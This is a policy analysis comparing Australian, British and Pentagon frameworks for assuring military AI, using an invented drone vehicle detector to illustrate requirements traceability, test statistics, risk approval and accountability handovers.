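In March 2026, five years after releasing the method, the Australian Department of Defence issued its own rules, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (copyright 2025). They cover AI from research to decommissioning, in both combat and support functions, and include frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, follows a separate framework.

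The policy requires Defence to use AI lawfully, follow five principles, and apply controls in proportion to the risk. The principles concern accountability, bias and harm, explainability, the effect on people, and reliability and security.

The main addition is the Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for a particular AI capability at its current life-cycle stage. Britain's senior officers for responsible AI, by contrast, each cover a whole part of the ministry. The role of Accountable Officer changes hands as the capability moves between stages, for example from the people who buy it to those who bring it into service, and officials must document each transfer. Accountable Officers can delegate tasks and authority but remain accountable. Other officials stay accountable for their own contributions, including decisions they made at earlier stages.

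Before a handover, the Accountable Officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them to the next officer. This part of the policy is promising because organisations easily lose information at handovers. An officer who took over the vehicle detector should learn that the trial covered only daylight and open country. If the regiment then used it at night in a forest, investigators could establish whether the new officer had received that warning.

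The handover must also cover the control model, which describes how people direct the system while it runs. A person may approve each action, or supervise and intervene when necessary, and some machines may work mainly with other machines. The Accountable Officer must ensure that the control model is appropriate and that users' training matches the risk. Other controls include robust testing and reviews after incidents. The explainability principle requires that an AI system's function and the relationship between its inputs and outputs be traceable.

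For AI in weapons, personnel must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on whether an Article 36 review is necessary and, if so, at which stages. The wording allows more than one review over a system's life but leaves the timing to lawyers' judgement.

Several outside bodies can examine what Defence does. Parliamentary committees hold inquiries, the Auditor-General reports to Parliament on Defence's performance, an inspector-general oversees the defence intelligence agencies, and an independent monitor reviews national security legislation. The policy does not give any of these general oversight bodies the task of approving an AI system before use. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, which is part of Defence, is responsible for checking compliance from day to day and is also supposed to accelerate Defence's use of AI.

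### What became binding

The policy is an internal rule that binds Defence personnel, not legislation, and its text sets no penalty for ignoring it. But it requires several things that the method could only recommend. Officials must be able to attribute every outcome to an identifiable person, and must document risks and set up controls at every stage of a system's life.

The policy mentions none of the three tools, and its list of related documents omits the method. Its five principles draw on a 2019 civilian ethics framework and a 2024 whole-of-government policy. Defence therefore returned to the kind of principles that the workshop's participants had considered insufficient on their own. It added some of the governance they wanted, particularly the Accountable Officer, but gave project teams no form to fill in or sequence of steps to follow.

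The requirements for records also became less specific. Devitt and colleagues wanted auditors to have access to a system's data, training and actions. The policy accepts the Auditor-General's general role, but does not specify what a system must log, how long Defence must keep the logs or who may read them. It replaces the "rewind" with a review after an incident, which will depend on whatever records exist. The policy also leaves out the two-part model of trust and the call for systems to report their confidence.

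### Too little detail or too much control

The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) describes the policy as close to a statement of intent and identifies putting it into practice as the challenge. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, describes what this could mean for a commander. In its scenario, an ally's AI model recommends a target at 2.47 a.m. with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander did not build the model and cannot fully audit it. According to the article, the policy provides principles for this situation, but published Australian doctrine does not yet set the standard for judging the commander.

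The article proposes procedures for units to try. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and any warning about its data, and the commander would acknowledge each before authorising the strike. A second person would have to agree if expected civilian harm passed a set threshold. Each strike based on an AI recommendation would also have a record of the model used and the checks people made. These steps would provide much of the decision traceability that the policy leaves vague, although the commander could not tell from a confidence score of 0.94 whether the model was trained on that kind of target.

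*The Cove*'s article also recommends that Defence set a rule for repeating an Article 36 review when someone updates, retrains or replaces a model behind a decision-support system. Lawyers still debate whether such software needs a new review in those cases.

In the April 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, Turillazzi proposes a minimum assurance package for decision-support systems. Important outputs would carry a record of the model version and its assumptions, and specialists would regularly try to make the system fail. In a crisis, operators could switch to a "slow mode" that requires stronger evidence and displays uncertainty. This mode would suit decisions about readiness or escalation better than missile defence, where the threat may arrive before the slower process finishes. Turillazzi also warns that auditing will not happen in practice unless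 Defence has enough technical staff of its own. Accountable Officers need that technical support too, because they can sign a statement of risks without being able to judge it.

Other critics worry that controls will keep useful systems out of service. Before the policy appeared, ASPI's *Aligning for advantage* (2025), a think-tank report, had urged Defence to design, test and deploy autonomous systems more quickly. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) argues that the new rules do not suit electronic warfare systems that learn in the field. These systems detect unfamiliar radio signals, such as a drone's control link, choose a way to jam them, and learn from each encounter, so their models may change by the hour. The author knows the technology but also has an interest in the outcome, because their company works on such systems.

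The author argues that the traceability rule is unachievable in practice because nobody can trace an input through the billions of parameters in a large model. The author also argues that officials who are personally accountable for outcomes will avoid fielding systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. The article cites a 2025 exercise in Estonia in which about ten drone operators put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day, and argues that forces without adaptive jammers will remain exposed. The author would judge officials by the rigour of testing and the arrangements for human supervision, much as soldiers are held responsible for acting reasonably but not for every unforeseeable result.

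The traceability objection depends on a demanding reading of the rule. A "traceable" relationship between inputs and outputs could mean an explanation of the model's internal workings, or it could mean a log of inputs and outputs with tests of how they relate, which a jammer could provide. The policy does not specify which meaning applies. The accountability objection is stronger because the policy limits the duty to mitigate bias and harm to what people can reasonably anticipate, but sets no such limit on accountability for outcomes. A cautious official will therefore prepare for the stricter standard.

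However, tests are also hard to rely on if the model changes every hour, since results from the morning's version may not apply by the afternoon. Conventional software could give testers something fixed to check by restricting the jammer's frequencies and power whatever the model learned, and an officer could reasonably answer for those limits. The policy's rule of proportionate controls appears to allow this. The risks are lower than for a weapon that selects human targets, although a jammer can disrupt civilian communications.

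Defence does not appear to have answered either group of critics directly. *From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas, 2026) introduces an August 2026 podcast in which Defence's chief data officer and its AI strategist discuss how autonomy changes decision-making while commanders remain accountable. The policy promises to adjust governance and controls further as the technology develops, and *The Cove*'s article reports that work on doctrine is under way. In the meantime, its author reminds commanders that they can refuse to authorise a strike.

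## The United Kingdom's directive on dependable AI

Australia's 2026 policy requires officials to document an AI system's risks but leaves engineers to work out which evidence to collect. Britain's directive on military AI, Part 1 of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), is much more detailed. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024 and describes it as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

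The MOD directive binds the ministry's own staff at every stage of a system's life, from early research to disposal. It covers object recognition in surveillance imagery, planning tools for headquarters and language models used in personnel work. It excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones, and office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk. The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice, and several important provisions are only recommendations.

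A cover note relaxes even the compulsory parts of the directive, describing it as "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot fully comply should understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance. They may also adapt requirements that their kind of AI cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk. A project can therefore follow the rules without having all the evidence they describe.

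### How machine learning breaks requirements traceability

Engineers traditionally write software requirements at three levels. System-level requirements define what the whole system must do. High-level software requirements define what the software must contribute to that. Low-level requirements describe how the software will do it, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code and a tester to check it.

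A system-level requirement for the invented drone detector might be that the drone reports the positions of armoured vehicles to the regiment. Two high-level software requirements follow. The software must convert a vehicle's position in the picture into a map reference, and it must mark armoured vehicles in daylight pictures of open country, missing fewer than one in twenty.

The map reference is easy to break down further. A low-level requirement can give the formula that combines the drone's position and height with its camera angle. A programmer turns the formula into a few lines of code, and a tester compares the results with surveyed landmarks. An engineer who reads those lines years later can trace them back to their purpose. Reviewers can also spot code with no requirement above it and ask why it is there.

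Recognising the vehicle is different because a low-level requirement would have to define which patterns of pixels count as an armoured vehicle. A rule such as "a box-shaped object with tracks and a turret" would be unreliable, since long grass hides tracks, some armoured vehicles have wheels, and a digger can look much the same from above. The team chose machine learning because nobody can write the rule out in full. Reviewers of the trained model cannot tell which of its parameters are used to detect turrets, or whether some do something nobody asked for.

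Under the MOD directive, teams should still keep the traditional links for any requirement they can break down, such as the map reference. Where learning breaks the links at this low level, teams must show that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement.

Data requirements specify the examples from which the model learns. For the detector, they might require 40,000 daylight pictures from the regiment's own type of camera, taken at heights of 300 to 1,500 metres in all four seasons, with a third of the vehicles partly hidden and two people checking every label. The high-level requirement must also describe the operating context, including how such features are distributed in the training and test data. A reader can then trace the words "open country in daylight" to a particular set of pictures.

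This link is weaker than the one it replaces, because a formula fixes what the code does, whereas a data specification only makes some behaviour likely. If every picture of a tank came from a firing range, the model might learn to recognise churned mud instead of the tank. The detector would then fail on tarmac, even if the pictures met every detail of the specification. The directive prescribes no method for showing that the algorithm and data meet the intent, so most of the evidence has to come from testing.

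The loss of traceability also affects the decision whether to use AI at all. Where an AI component carries a major risk or worse, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get the agreement of the appropriate level of management. It must also analyse the hazards the AI introduces, including faulty data, and report any new ones to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. This duty addresses the failure in the Patriot programme, where testers knew about misclassified tracks but the crews did not.

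### The evidence a team has to produce

The demands for evidence in the MOD directive run from the collection of data to use in the field:

- **Provenance and configuration control.** The team must record the history of its data from collection until the AI takes it in, and control versions of the data as strictly as versions of the AI. If someone corrects 500 labels in the detector's training set, the result is a new version of the data.
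- **Independent verification data.** Developers train the model on one set of pictures and use another to judge when it has trained enough. A separate team then verifies the model on a third set.
- **Tests across and beyond the ODD.** Tests must include the boundaries of the operational design domain and realistic rare cases, such as dusk or light fog for the detector. The team must also show that the system behaves safely outside the ODD. At night, for example, the detector might display a warning rather than an empty map.
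- **Regression tests.** These follow every retraining. A version retrained for snow still has to find vehicles on grass.
- **Monitoring in use.** The unit must monitor the surroundings, to confirm that the system is still inside its ODD, and the system's performance.

The data should also be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, properties that the ministry took from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2021) by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. Completeness and balance can conflict. Complete data reflects how often things occur in the real world, while balanced data may contain extra examples of rare things so that the model learns to recognise them. If one vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, a representative set of 10,000 vehicles includes 50 ambulances, and developers might reasonably raise that to 1,000.

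Testing on a faithful set can also miss a serious fault. Suppose the detector mislabels 10% of ambulances and 2% of all other vehicles. Its overall error rate on the faithful set is 2.04%, barely above the 2% it would have if it handled ambulances as well as other vehicles. Testers would have to report the error rate for ambulances separately to reveal the fault.

The directive allows a team to split one collection of pictures into three sets, as long as it checks that each set resembles the whole. The verification set may then be only partly independent, because neighbouring frames from the same flight could end up in both it and the training set. The detector would then score well by recognising a vehicle it had already seen from almost the same angle. The directive recommends collecting verification data separately where possible, which would prevent this, but does not require it.

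The word "should" matters most in the clause on sufficiency. The directive requires tests but only recommends evidence that the team has tested enough, such as a measure of how much of the ODD the trials covered. In the three-line assurance case for the detector, that evidence supports the middle line, the argument. The risk owner must judge whether the evidence is adequate, but the team has no firm duty to explain why it is. The directive also sets no figure for how much testing is enough.

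Monitoring a detector in wartime would be harder than the clause suggests. A unit can easily compare the light, season and terrain with the ODD, but measuring performance requires someone to know the right answer. Operators can report a false alarm after checking the supposed tank, but they will not know about a vehicle the detector missed unless they find it some other way, perhaps when it opens fire. Field reports would therefore tend to overstate the detector's performance. For important or risky decisions, the directive recommends that a subject expert also check the output.

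The directive contains little on decision traceability. Senior leaders must keep evidence of how they managed ethical risks, so an investigator should be able to find out who approved the detector and why. No clause specifies what a system must log while it runs. Other internal policies may do so, but a team could comply with the directive without recording what the detector marked on a particular morning.

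### Assurance risk and the comparison with people

When a regiment accepts that its detector misses 3% of vehicles, it also accepts the risk that the 3% figure is wrong. The trial may have been unrepresentative, or the model may behave in ways that nobody foresaw. The MOD directive calls this "assurance risk", risk that comes from the assurance process. Its usual causes are imprecise requirements, reduced traceability, great complexity, unpredictable individual outputs and adaptive behaviour.

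The directive bars adopting AI where these problems present too much risk, but it sets no threshold and gives no examples. The rule would apply most clearly where an error would be disastrous, no test could resemble real use and no conventional safeguard could catch a bad output. Software that decided whether a nuclear attack had begun might be such a case, since nobody could test it on a real attack.

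The ministry does not expect to use the rule often. In its cover note, it accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver safely and ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a team following the directive will find a way to do so. Assurance risk is difficult to estimate, because the team with the least evidence is the least able to judge how wrong its figures might be. A prohibition that depends on such estimates will probably stop fewer projects than it should.

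Short of that point, a team does not have to show that its AI is free of errors. Some systems can tolerate wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. For instance, the same vehicle appears in many successive frames, so if the detector misses it in one of them, this may do no harm. Where AI replaces people or older technology, the team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. The directive's example is route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when a person planned the route. The directive calls this principle "Globally At Least Equivalent" when applied to performance targets.

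The comparison is fair in one respect, since without it a force might reject a machine for errors that its own staff make every day. But it requires a baseline, and a force may never have measured how many vehicles its human analysts miss. It also allows an average to conceal a change in where the errors occur. Suppose a trial has 1,800 vehicles in the open and 200 under trees:

| | Missed in the open | Missed under trees | Missed overall |
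|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 90 (5%) | 10 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| Detector | 20 (about 1%) | 80 (40%) | 100 (5%) |

Overall, the detector performs as well as the analysts. But if the enemy notices the pattern and parks half its vehicles under trees, the detector will miss about 21% of them, while the analysts will still miss 5%. The directive recommends that risk analyses cover the predictable behaviour of adversaries, which should expose the problem if the team has broken down its results by terrain. A detector with the same error rate as the analysts will also make ten times as many mistakes if it examines ten times as many pictures.

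### Who approves a system

Under the MOD directive, every use of AI must have an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Harm here includes physical injury, psychological harm and discrimination. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
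| Major | A body that oversees defence as a whole, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Teams must assess the risk at the start and again whenever a change in the project's scope or outputs might alter it. Even a cheap project can go to ministers, which is sensible because a small software contract can have serious consequences. Uses in weapons, and uses that are novel or contentious, deserve special attention. Teams must refer them to the ministry's AI policy unit if the ethical risk is serious enough that the department's top leaders should own it.

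The scheme's weakness is that its ratings depend on residual risk, which the directive defines as the severity of a risk when controls are in place and "working as intended". Suppose the detector might mark an ambulance as a fighting vehicle, a severe risk, and the team's main control is an analyst who checks every mark before anyone acts on it. If the control works, the risk may fall to moderate, and the Army itself can approve the detector. But if tired analysts accept almost everything on the screen, as the Patriot crew did in 2003, the risk is still severe and the second permanent under-secretary should have made the decision. Optimism about the controls therefore means that someone less senior examines them. Much of the problem would disappear if the team could count the check as a control only with evidence that analysts catch such errors.

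Even after approval, the ministry must safely halt development or use if severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, until it can manage the risk. A system found to be operating outside acceptable bounds must leave service until people "at the appropriate level" have reviewed it. The directive does not specify who gives the order, which could cause delay during an operation.

### Who answers for it

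Each main part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Under the MOD directive, every AI project must identify its officer, and the people in charge of medium- or high-risk projects must inform that officer about them. The directive does not explain how "medium" and "high" correspond to the five ratings from minor to critical.

When a system moves from one organisation to another, such as from developers to the Army, the departing officer must check that the receiving organisation has proper arrangements for accountability. The new officer must understand and accept the risk of using the product. Australia's policy later required a similar handover between its Accountable Officers. The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* calls the British officer's role "strategic and facilitative". Most risks stay with the owners of individual projects, who pass the significant ones upwards.

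If the detector led a unit to attack an ambulance, an inquiry would therefore have to look at several people. The senior officer would answer for whether the Army had a working process, and the project's owner for how the team had managed the known risk of confusion. To prevent gaps in responsibility, the directive requires a statement of who is ultimately responsible for the system in every agreed context of use. If the context changes, the ministry must check again that the lines of responsibility are clear.

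The executive board of each main part of the ministry must give the second permanent under-secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, supported by "auditable evidence". The directive does not name anyone to audit that evidence. Large projects, and those with significant ethical risk, should have an ethics manager and an independent means of ethics assurance. The manager may still hold another job on the project if they can show enough competence and independence.

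So most of the people who can check a British system belong to the ministry. The main source of outside advice is an ethics advisory panel, set up in 2021, which includes academics, industry figures and critics from civil society. It had met ten times by October 2025. The panel comments on draft policies and reviews case studies, but the ministry decides whether to field a system.

### What the senior officers reported in 2025

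The first statements under the directive led to the MOD's *Laying the Groundwork*, published less than a year after JSP 936. Seventeen organisations had appointed senior officers, including the Army, the Royal Navy and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker the ministry owns. A minority of them were not yet using AI. The ministry judged its work on responsible AI to be at a "formative stage".

The need for more qualified and experienced people appeared in all the statements, and the ministry considered it its most significant challenge. It had to recruit AI specialists, train some existing staff to a high level and give everyone else a basic understanding of AI. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training in AI ethics. In some, the technical experts supported the senior officer on top of their main jobs, which worked for selected projects but would be hard to sustain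 as the number of systems grew.

The shortage affects almost everything else in the directive. A verification team can be separate only if there are enough specialists to staff it, and a risk owner without expert advice cannot judge whether a trial is representative. The ministry also acknowledged that turning high-level policy into practical guidance for particular uses was "an ongoing task". Organisations wanted more consistent contract terms too, and CSIS has since made the related criticism that the directive's duties to monitor and reassure do not yet translate into concrete contract clauses.

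More encouragingly, several organisations had built the directive into their existing assurance processes, and some had placed working-level AI officers in units, with a clear route for reporting problems to the senior officer. A sergeant with doubts about the detector could use that route to reach someone able to act on them. The Army supported careful planning but warned that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic".

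The ministry's overall conclusion, that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, is hard to test. It rests on organisations' self-assessments, and the published summary gives no count of AI systems, no breakdown by risk rating and no example of a refused or withdrawn project. The summary's last paragraph promises work on "these recommendations", but the document lists none. Security would justify withholding details of particular weapons, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the number of projects at each risk rating. Those figures would let Parliament see whether the higher levels of approval were in use.

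### Guidance and criticism since then

In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which gives technical guidance on AI within the ministry, published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* to help teams apply the directive. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook includes a map of the assurance process that shows recommended activities, the evidence each requires and when teams should escalate problems. The handbook also has checklists and templates for documenting models and whole systems. It treats assurance as a cycle that teams repeat as risks change, and it recommends involving business, technical and user groups in testing.

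These materials partly address the senior officers' complaint about the gap between policy and practice. A team with the process map would know when to gather evidence and whom to tell. But when Whittaker wrote the summary, the handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still in development. That section covers the same topics as the directive's risk ratings, where project teams most need worked examples. The directive had left the framework for assessing ethical risk to a later Part 2, and preliminary guidance circulated only within the ministry.

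Cockburn and Farrow reviewed the directive clause by clause in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026) and grouped the difficulties of applying it into eight areas. They put the adequacy of evidence and argument first, which fits, because the directive does not require a case that testing was sufficient. An AI-generated summary, PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, also mentions evidence management, human-AI interaction and ethics. According to the summary, the paper concludes that JSP 936 offers a foundation for governance but needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Cockburn and Farrow worked from the text of the requirements, so their review can identify where teams are likely to struggle but not how often they do. The senior officers' statements, which came from organisations trying to apply the directive, support the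 review's findings on guidance and skills.

The Commons Defence Committee was more worried that the ministry was moving too slowly. Its report, published by UK Parliament, called for cultural change in the ministry, more comfort with risk-taking and fewer barriers for smaller suppliers. Guidehouse, a consultancy, dates the committee's criticism to early 2025 and adds that the ministry had missed several targets in its digital strategy. The committee's demands are compatible with the directive if they mean more experiments and quicker decisions, but not if they mean fielding systems with less evidence, because assurance risk would then rise without anyone having decided to accept it.

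Campaigners have the opposite concern. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise doubts about human control as Britain speeds up its adoption of military AI. The public record supports the point about secrecy, at least for the annual statements. The written safeguards are fairly demanding, but it is unclear how fully teams apply them.

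*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) describes a small test of the directive's application in November 2026. A Freedom of Information request found that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify information produced by AI. The MOD directive requires any document or image made with the help of AI to state this clearly, and its own foreword carries such a notice. The ministry's practice may still comply, because labelling each document does not require a central register, and the directive excludes office tools from its scope when the risk is low, leaving users to check the output. However, a document that sets defence policy is not obviously low-risk, and without central records the ministry cannot easily tell whether staff are labelling their work.

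The directive commits the ministry to a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. In January 2026, defence minister Luke Pollard was still citing JSP 936 when asked about the effect on joint operations of putting the Grok chatbot on American military networks (Parallel Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2026). AGORA's database entry, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, lists the November 2024 text as the enacted version. The ministry does not appear to have published a replacement.

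## The Pentagon's proposal for assurance by claims and evidence

Britain's directive requires teams to test their AI but only recommends that they show why the tests were enough. The framework that Kapusta and colleagues proposed in 2025 would require teams to show this. Kapusta and colleagues work for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They built on a more general process from MITRE (2024), in which a team works out what assurance a system needs, then ranks, evaluates and manages its risks. They added the Pentagon's terms and the approvals that a military system needs before it enters service.

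### The top-level claim

Every system has the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The project team cannot replace this claim with an easier one, but it does write the scope, the intended outcomes and the detailed claims underneath, so it could make assurance easier by choosing a narrow scope. For example, a detector intended only for use over desert at noon under clear skies would be easy to assure but nearly useless.

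The claim covers the system's whole life, so it is harder to support than a test result. A trial shows how a detector performed last spring, but the claim also covers how it will perform next winter. The team therefore needs a plan for noticing when its evidence is out of date.

A system counts as "assured" only if the evidence is good and the relevant stakeholders have confidence in the top-level claim and accept the case for it.

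The definition of risk, a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability, comes from the Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. Kapusta and colleagues widen "harm" to include damage to society and to the mission, so the same method can cover both a crashed drone and a bad recommendation.

### Three phases

The framework has three phases, and teams can go back to an earlier one when they find a problem.

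| Phase | Main documents | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | A description of the need, the system, its scope and its foreseeable misuse; the assurance claims; an assurance plan with roles, a schedule and rules for judging the case | No separate gate, but the team writes the rules for the later ones |
| Establish | Assessment results, a record of improvements, the assurance cases | Review of the case, then acceptance of the top-level claim |
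| Maintain | Monitoring data, incident reports, requests for modifications, an updated plan | Review of modifications; reassessment at regular intervals and after major changes or unexpected risks |

During preparation, the team decides how reviewers will judge the case, before it has any results. Otherwise, a team that had measured a miss rate of 6% would be tempted to set the acceptable limit at 7%.

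In the second phase, the team plans an assessment, carries it out, fixes any problems it finds and checks that the fixes worked, repeating the cycle as many times as necessary. Early rounds look for hazards, and later ones test the system in realistic conditions. The system leaves this phase only when the stakeholders accept its top-level case. After fielding, it stays assured only while it operates within its scope, remains effective and poses acceptable risks.

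Each project decides how strict its gates are. The framework does not specify an acceptable error rate, test methods or who must accept a case. The system's developers write the criteria that other people use to express their confidence. "Appropriate stakeholders" must review the case, but none of them has to be independent of the project. Kapusta and colleagues left many details open so that existing standards could fill them in. Britain's directive, however, does tie the seniority of the approver to the severity of the risk.

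### Why one case should cover every review

The Pentagon already has performance tests, safety evaluations, cyber security authorisations and ethics reviews, each with its own specialists and checklists. Lawyers, for example, check compliance with rules such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The difficulty is with faults that span more than one of these areas.

The paper's example is a robot that passes separate security and safety reviews although a doctored image could make it move dangerously. An attacker might stick a printed pattern on an object in the robot's path. The camera photographs the pattern accurately, but the model misclassifies the object, and the motors carry out the wrong movement as instructed. The security team finds no intrusion into the software, and the safety board finds no mechanical failure.

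In a joint case, the team would have to support a claim that the robot moves safely even if someone tampers with what it sees. Neither group's report would count as evidence for that, so the team would find the gap before the robot entered service. The method still depends on someone thinking of the claim. Kapusta and colleagues suggest creating a database of hazards common to AI systems, which would help teams that have never seen such an attack.

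A joint case should also save work, because one trial report could support several claims. Developers now repeat tests and write slightly different reports for parallel offices. However, an error in a shared report would weaken every claim that relies on it.

### A worked case

The invented drone detector can show how such a case works. The top-level claim is that, in daylight over open country, version 3 will help a regiment's analysts find armoured vehicles without unacceptable risk, for as long as the regiment uses it. Four sub-claims support it:

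| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Finding: version 3 misses fewer than one armoured vehicle in twenty | In an independent trial, it missed 61 of 2,000 |
| Ambulances: it marks fewer than 1% of ambulances as fighting vehicles | It made no such error on 300 pictures of ambulances |
| Tampering: paint and patterned panels do not raise the miss rate to one in twenty | Specialists tried to hide 200 vehicles, and it missed three |
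| Limits: analysts stop relying on it outside its scope at least 19 times in 20 | In exercises at dusk, in snow and in forest, they did so on all 60 occasions |

A reviewer should ask whether the top-level claim could be false even if all four sub-claims were true. It could be, for instance if version 3 marked tractors as tanks, so a full case would need more sub-claims. A reviewer can also find gaps by comparing the case with a list of test types. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes tests of the model, tests of the model within a larger system, tests of how well it helps people make decisions, and tests in realistic missions against realistic adversaries. The case has no evidence about the model within the larger system, such as whether its marks appear in the right place on the map.

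### How much a clean trial proves

The 300 ambulance pictures do not show that the error rate is zero. Setting the earlier formula for a run without failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
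| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 30 trials or more, three divided by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, so lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. This quickly becomes impractical. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) cites a target of one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands for the most critical safety functions in industry. Showing that a system meets this target by trials alone would take about 30,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure.

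A similar calculation works when there are failures. If the 2,000 vehicles in the main trial were independent, 61 misses give an upper bound of just under 4% on the miss rate, which supports the claim that fewer than one in twenty vehicles are missed.

The 95% figure means that if the true error rate were 1% or more, fewer than one in twenty trials of 300 pictures would be free of errors. But a contractor who tests 20 versions this way, each with an error rate of exactly 1%, has a 63% chance of at least one error-free trial by luck. If the assurance case mentions only that version, its readers cannot know that luck played a part.

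### An objection and a repair

Suppose a reviewer asks where the 300 ambulance pictures came from and learns that they are video frames from ten flights, 30 per flight, and that the drone circled a single ambulance on each flight. The formula is valid only if the result on one picture doesn't help predict the result on another. Frames from one flight show the same vehicle in the same light, with the same dirt and much of the same background, so if the detector recognises the ambulance in one frame, it will almost certainly recognise it a second later.

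At worst, all 30 frames from a flight succeed or fail together. The team then has ten trials instead of 300, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. If the frames are less correlated, a common rough correction is to divide the total number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of frames per flight and *r* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 30 and *r* = 0.5, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the bound is about 15%. Engineers call an objection like this a defeater. It means that the team has too little evidence to rule out the detector confusing ambulances with fighting vehicles, not that the detector does confuse them.

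To repair the ambulance claim, the team needs about 300 separate encounters, with one picture chosen at random from each. If one vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, the team would have to photograph about 60,000 vehicles to find 300 by chance. It therefore borrows ambulances and varies the place, light, angle and dirt.

Suppose version 3 marks four of these 300 ambulances as fighting vehicles. The estimated error rate is 1.3%, and the upper bound is about 3%, so the evidence still does not support the claim. The team could ask the responsible officer to accept the higher rate, provided analysts check every mark and a test shows they catch such errors. Instead, it retrains the model and tests version 4 on 300 ambulances that the model has not seen. Version 4 makes no errors, which supports the ambulance claim for that version.

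The other three sub-claims still rest on tests of version 3, so the team has to repeat those tests. It should be particularly suspicious of the tampering claim, because version 4 may have learned to recognise ambulances by their red crosses. An enemy could then hide a tank by painting a red cross on it. Separate legal and security reviews could easily miss this new weakness, because the lawyers would see a better result and the security team might not know that anything had changed.

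### When conditions change

Even a well-run trial bounds the error rate only for the mix of conditions it sampled. Suppose version 4 does rely on red crosses and makes an error whenever mud covers one. In the dry weather of the trial, mud covers the cross on one ambulance in 200, so the error rate is 0.5%, well within the claim, and version 4 has a 22% chance of getting through 300 encounters without an error. After a week of rain, mud covers half the crosses and the error rate rises to 50%. The 1% bound no longer applies, even though the software is the same and the team calculated the bound correctly.

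Monitoring in the framework's third phase is supposed to catch such changes. Adler and Klaes describe doing this by attaching measurable indicators to a case's claims and assumptions. The detector's case would list visible markings as an assumption, and the regiment would count how often mud hid them. If the count rose, analysts would know to stop relying on the 1% figure.

Suppliers can also invalidate a trial by updating their model, which leaves the team with no trials of the new version. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice.

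### Arguing for the answer one wants

Critics object that people who write assurance cases start from the conclusion. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe", whether or not it is. Because of confirmation bias, people tend to notice and interpret evidence in ways that confirm the goal they have set themselves. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias.

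Leveson would search for ways a system could become dangerous instead of certifying it on the basis of arguments for its safety. When analysts did this for an American missile defence system, they found so many ways an accidental launch could happen that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. Leveson developed the search method, so is not a neutral judge of it, but the example shows that looking for danger can reveal faults that component tests miss.

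The best-known failure of a safety case was also military. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe in an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the inquiry, recounts that the manufacturers wrote the aircraft's safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained it, very few of whom knew the case existed. The manufacturers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, when officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint presentation.

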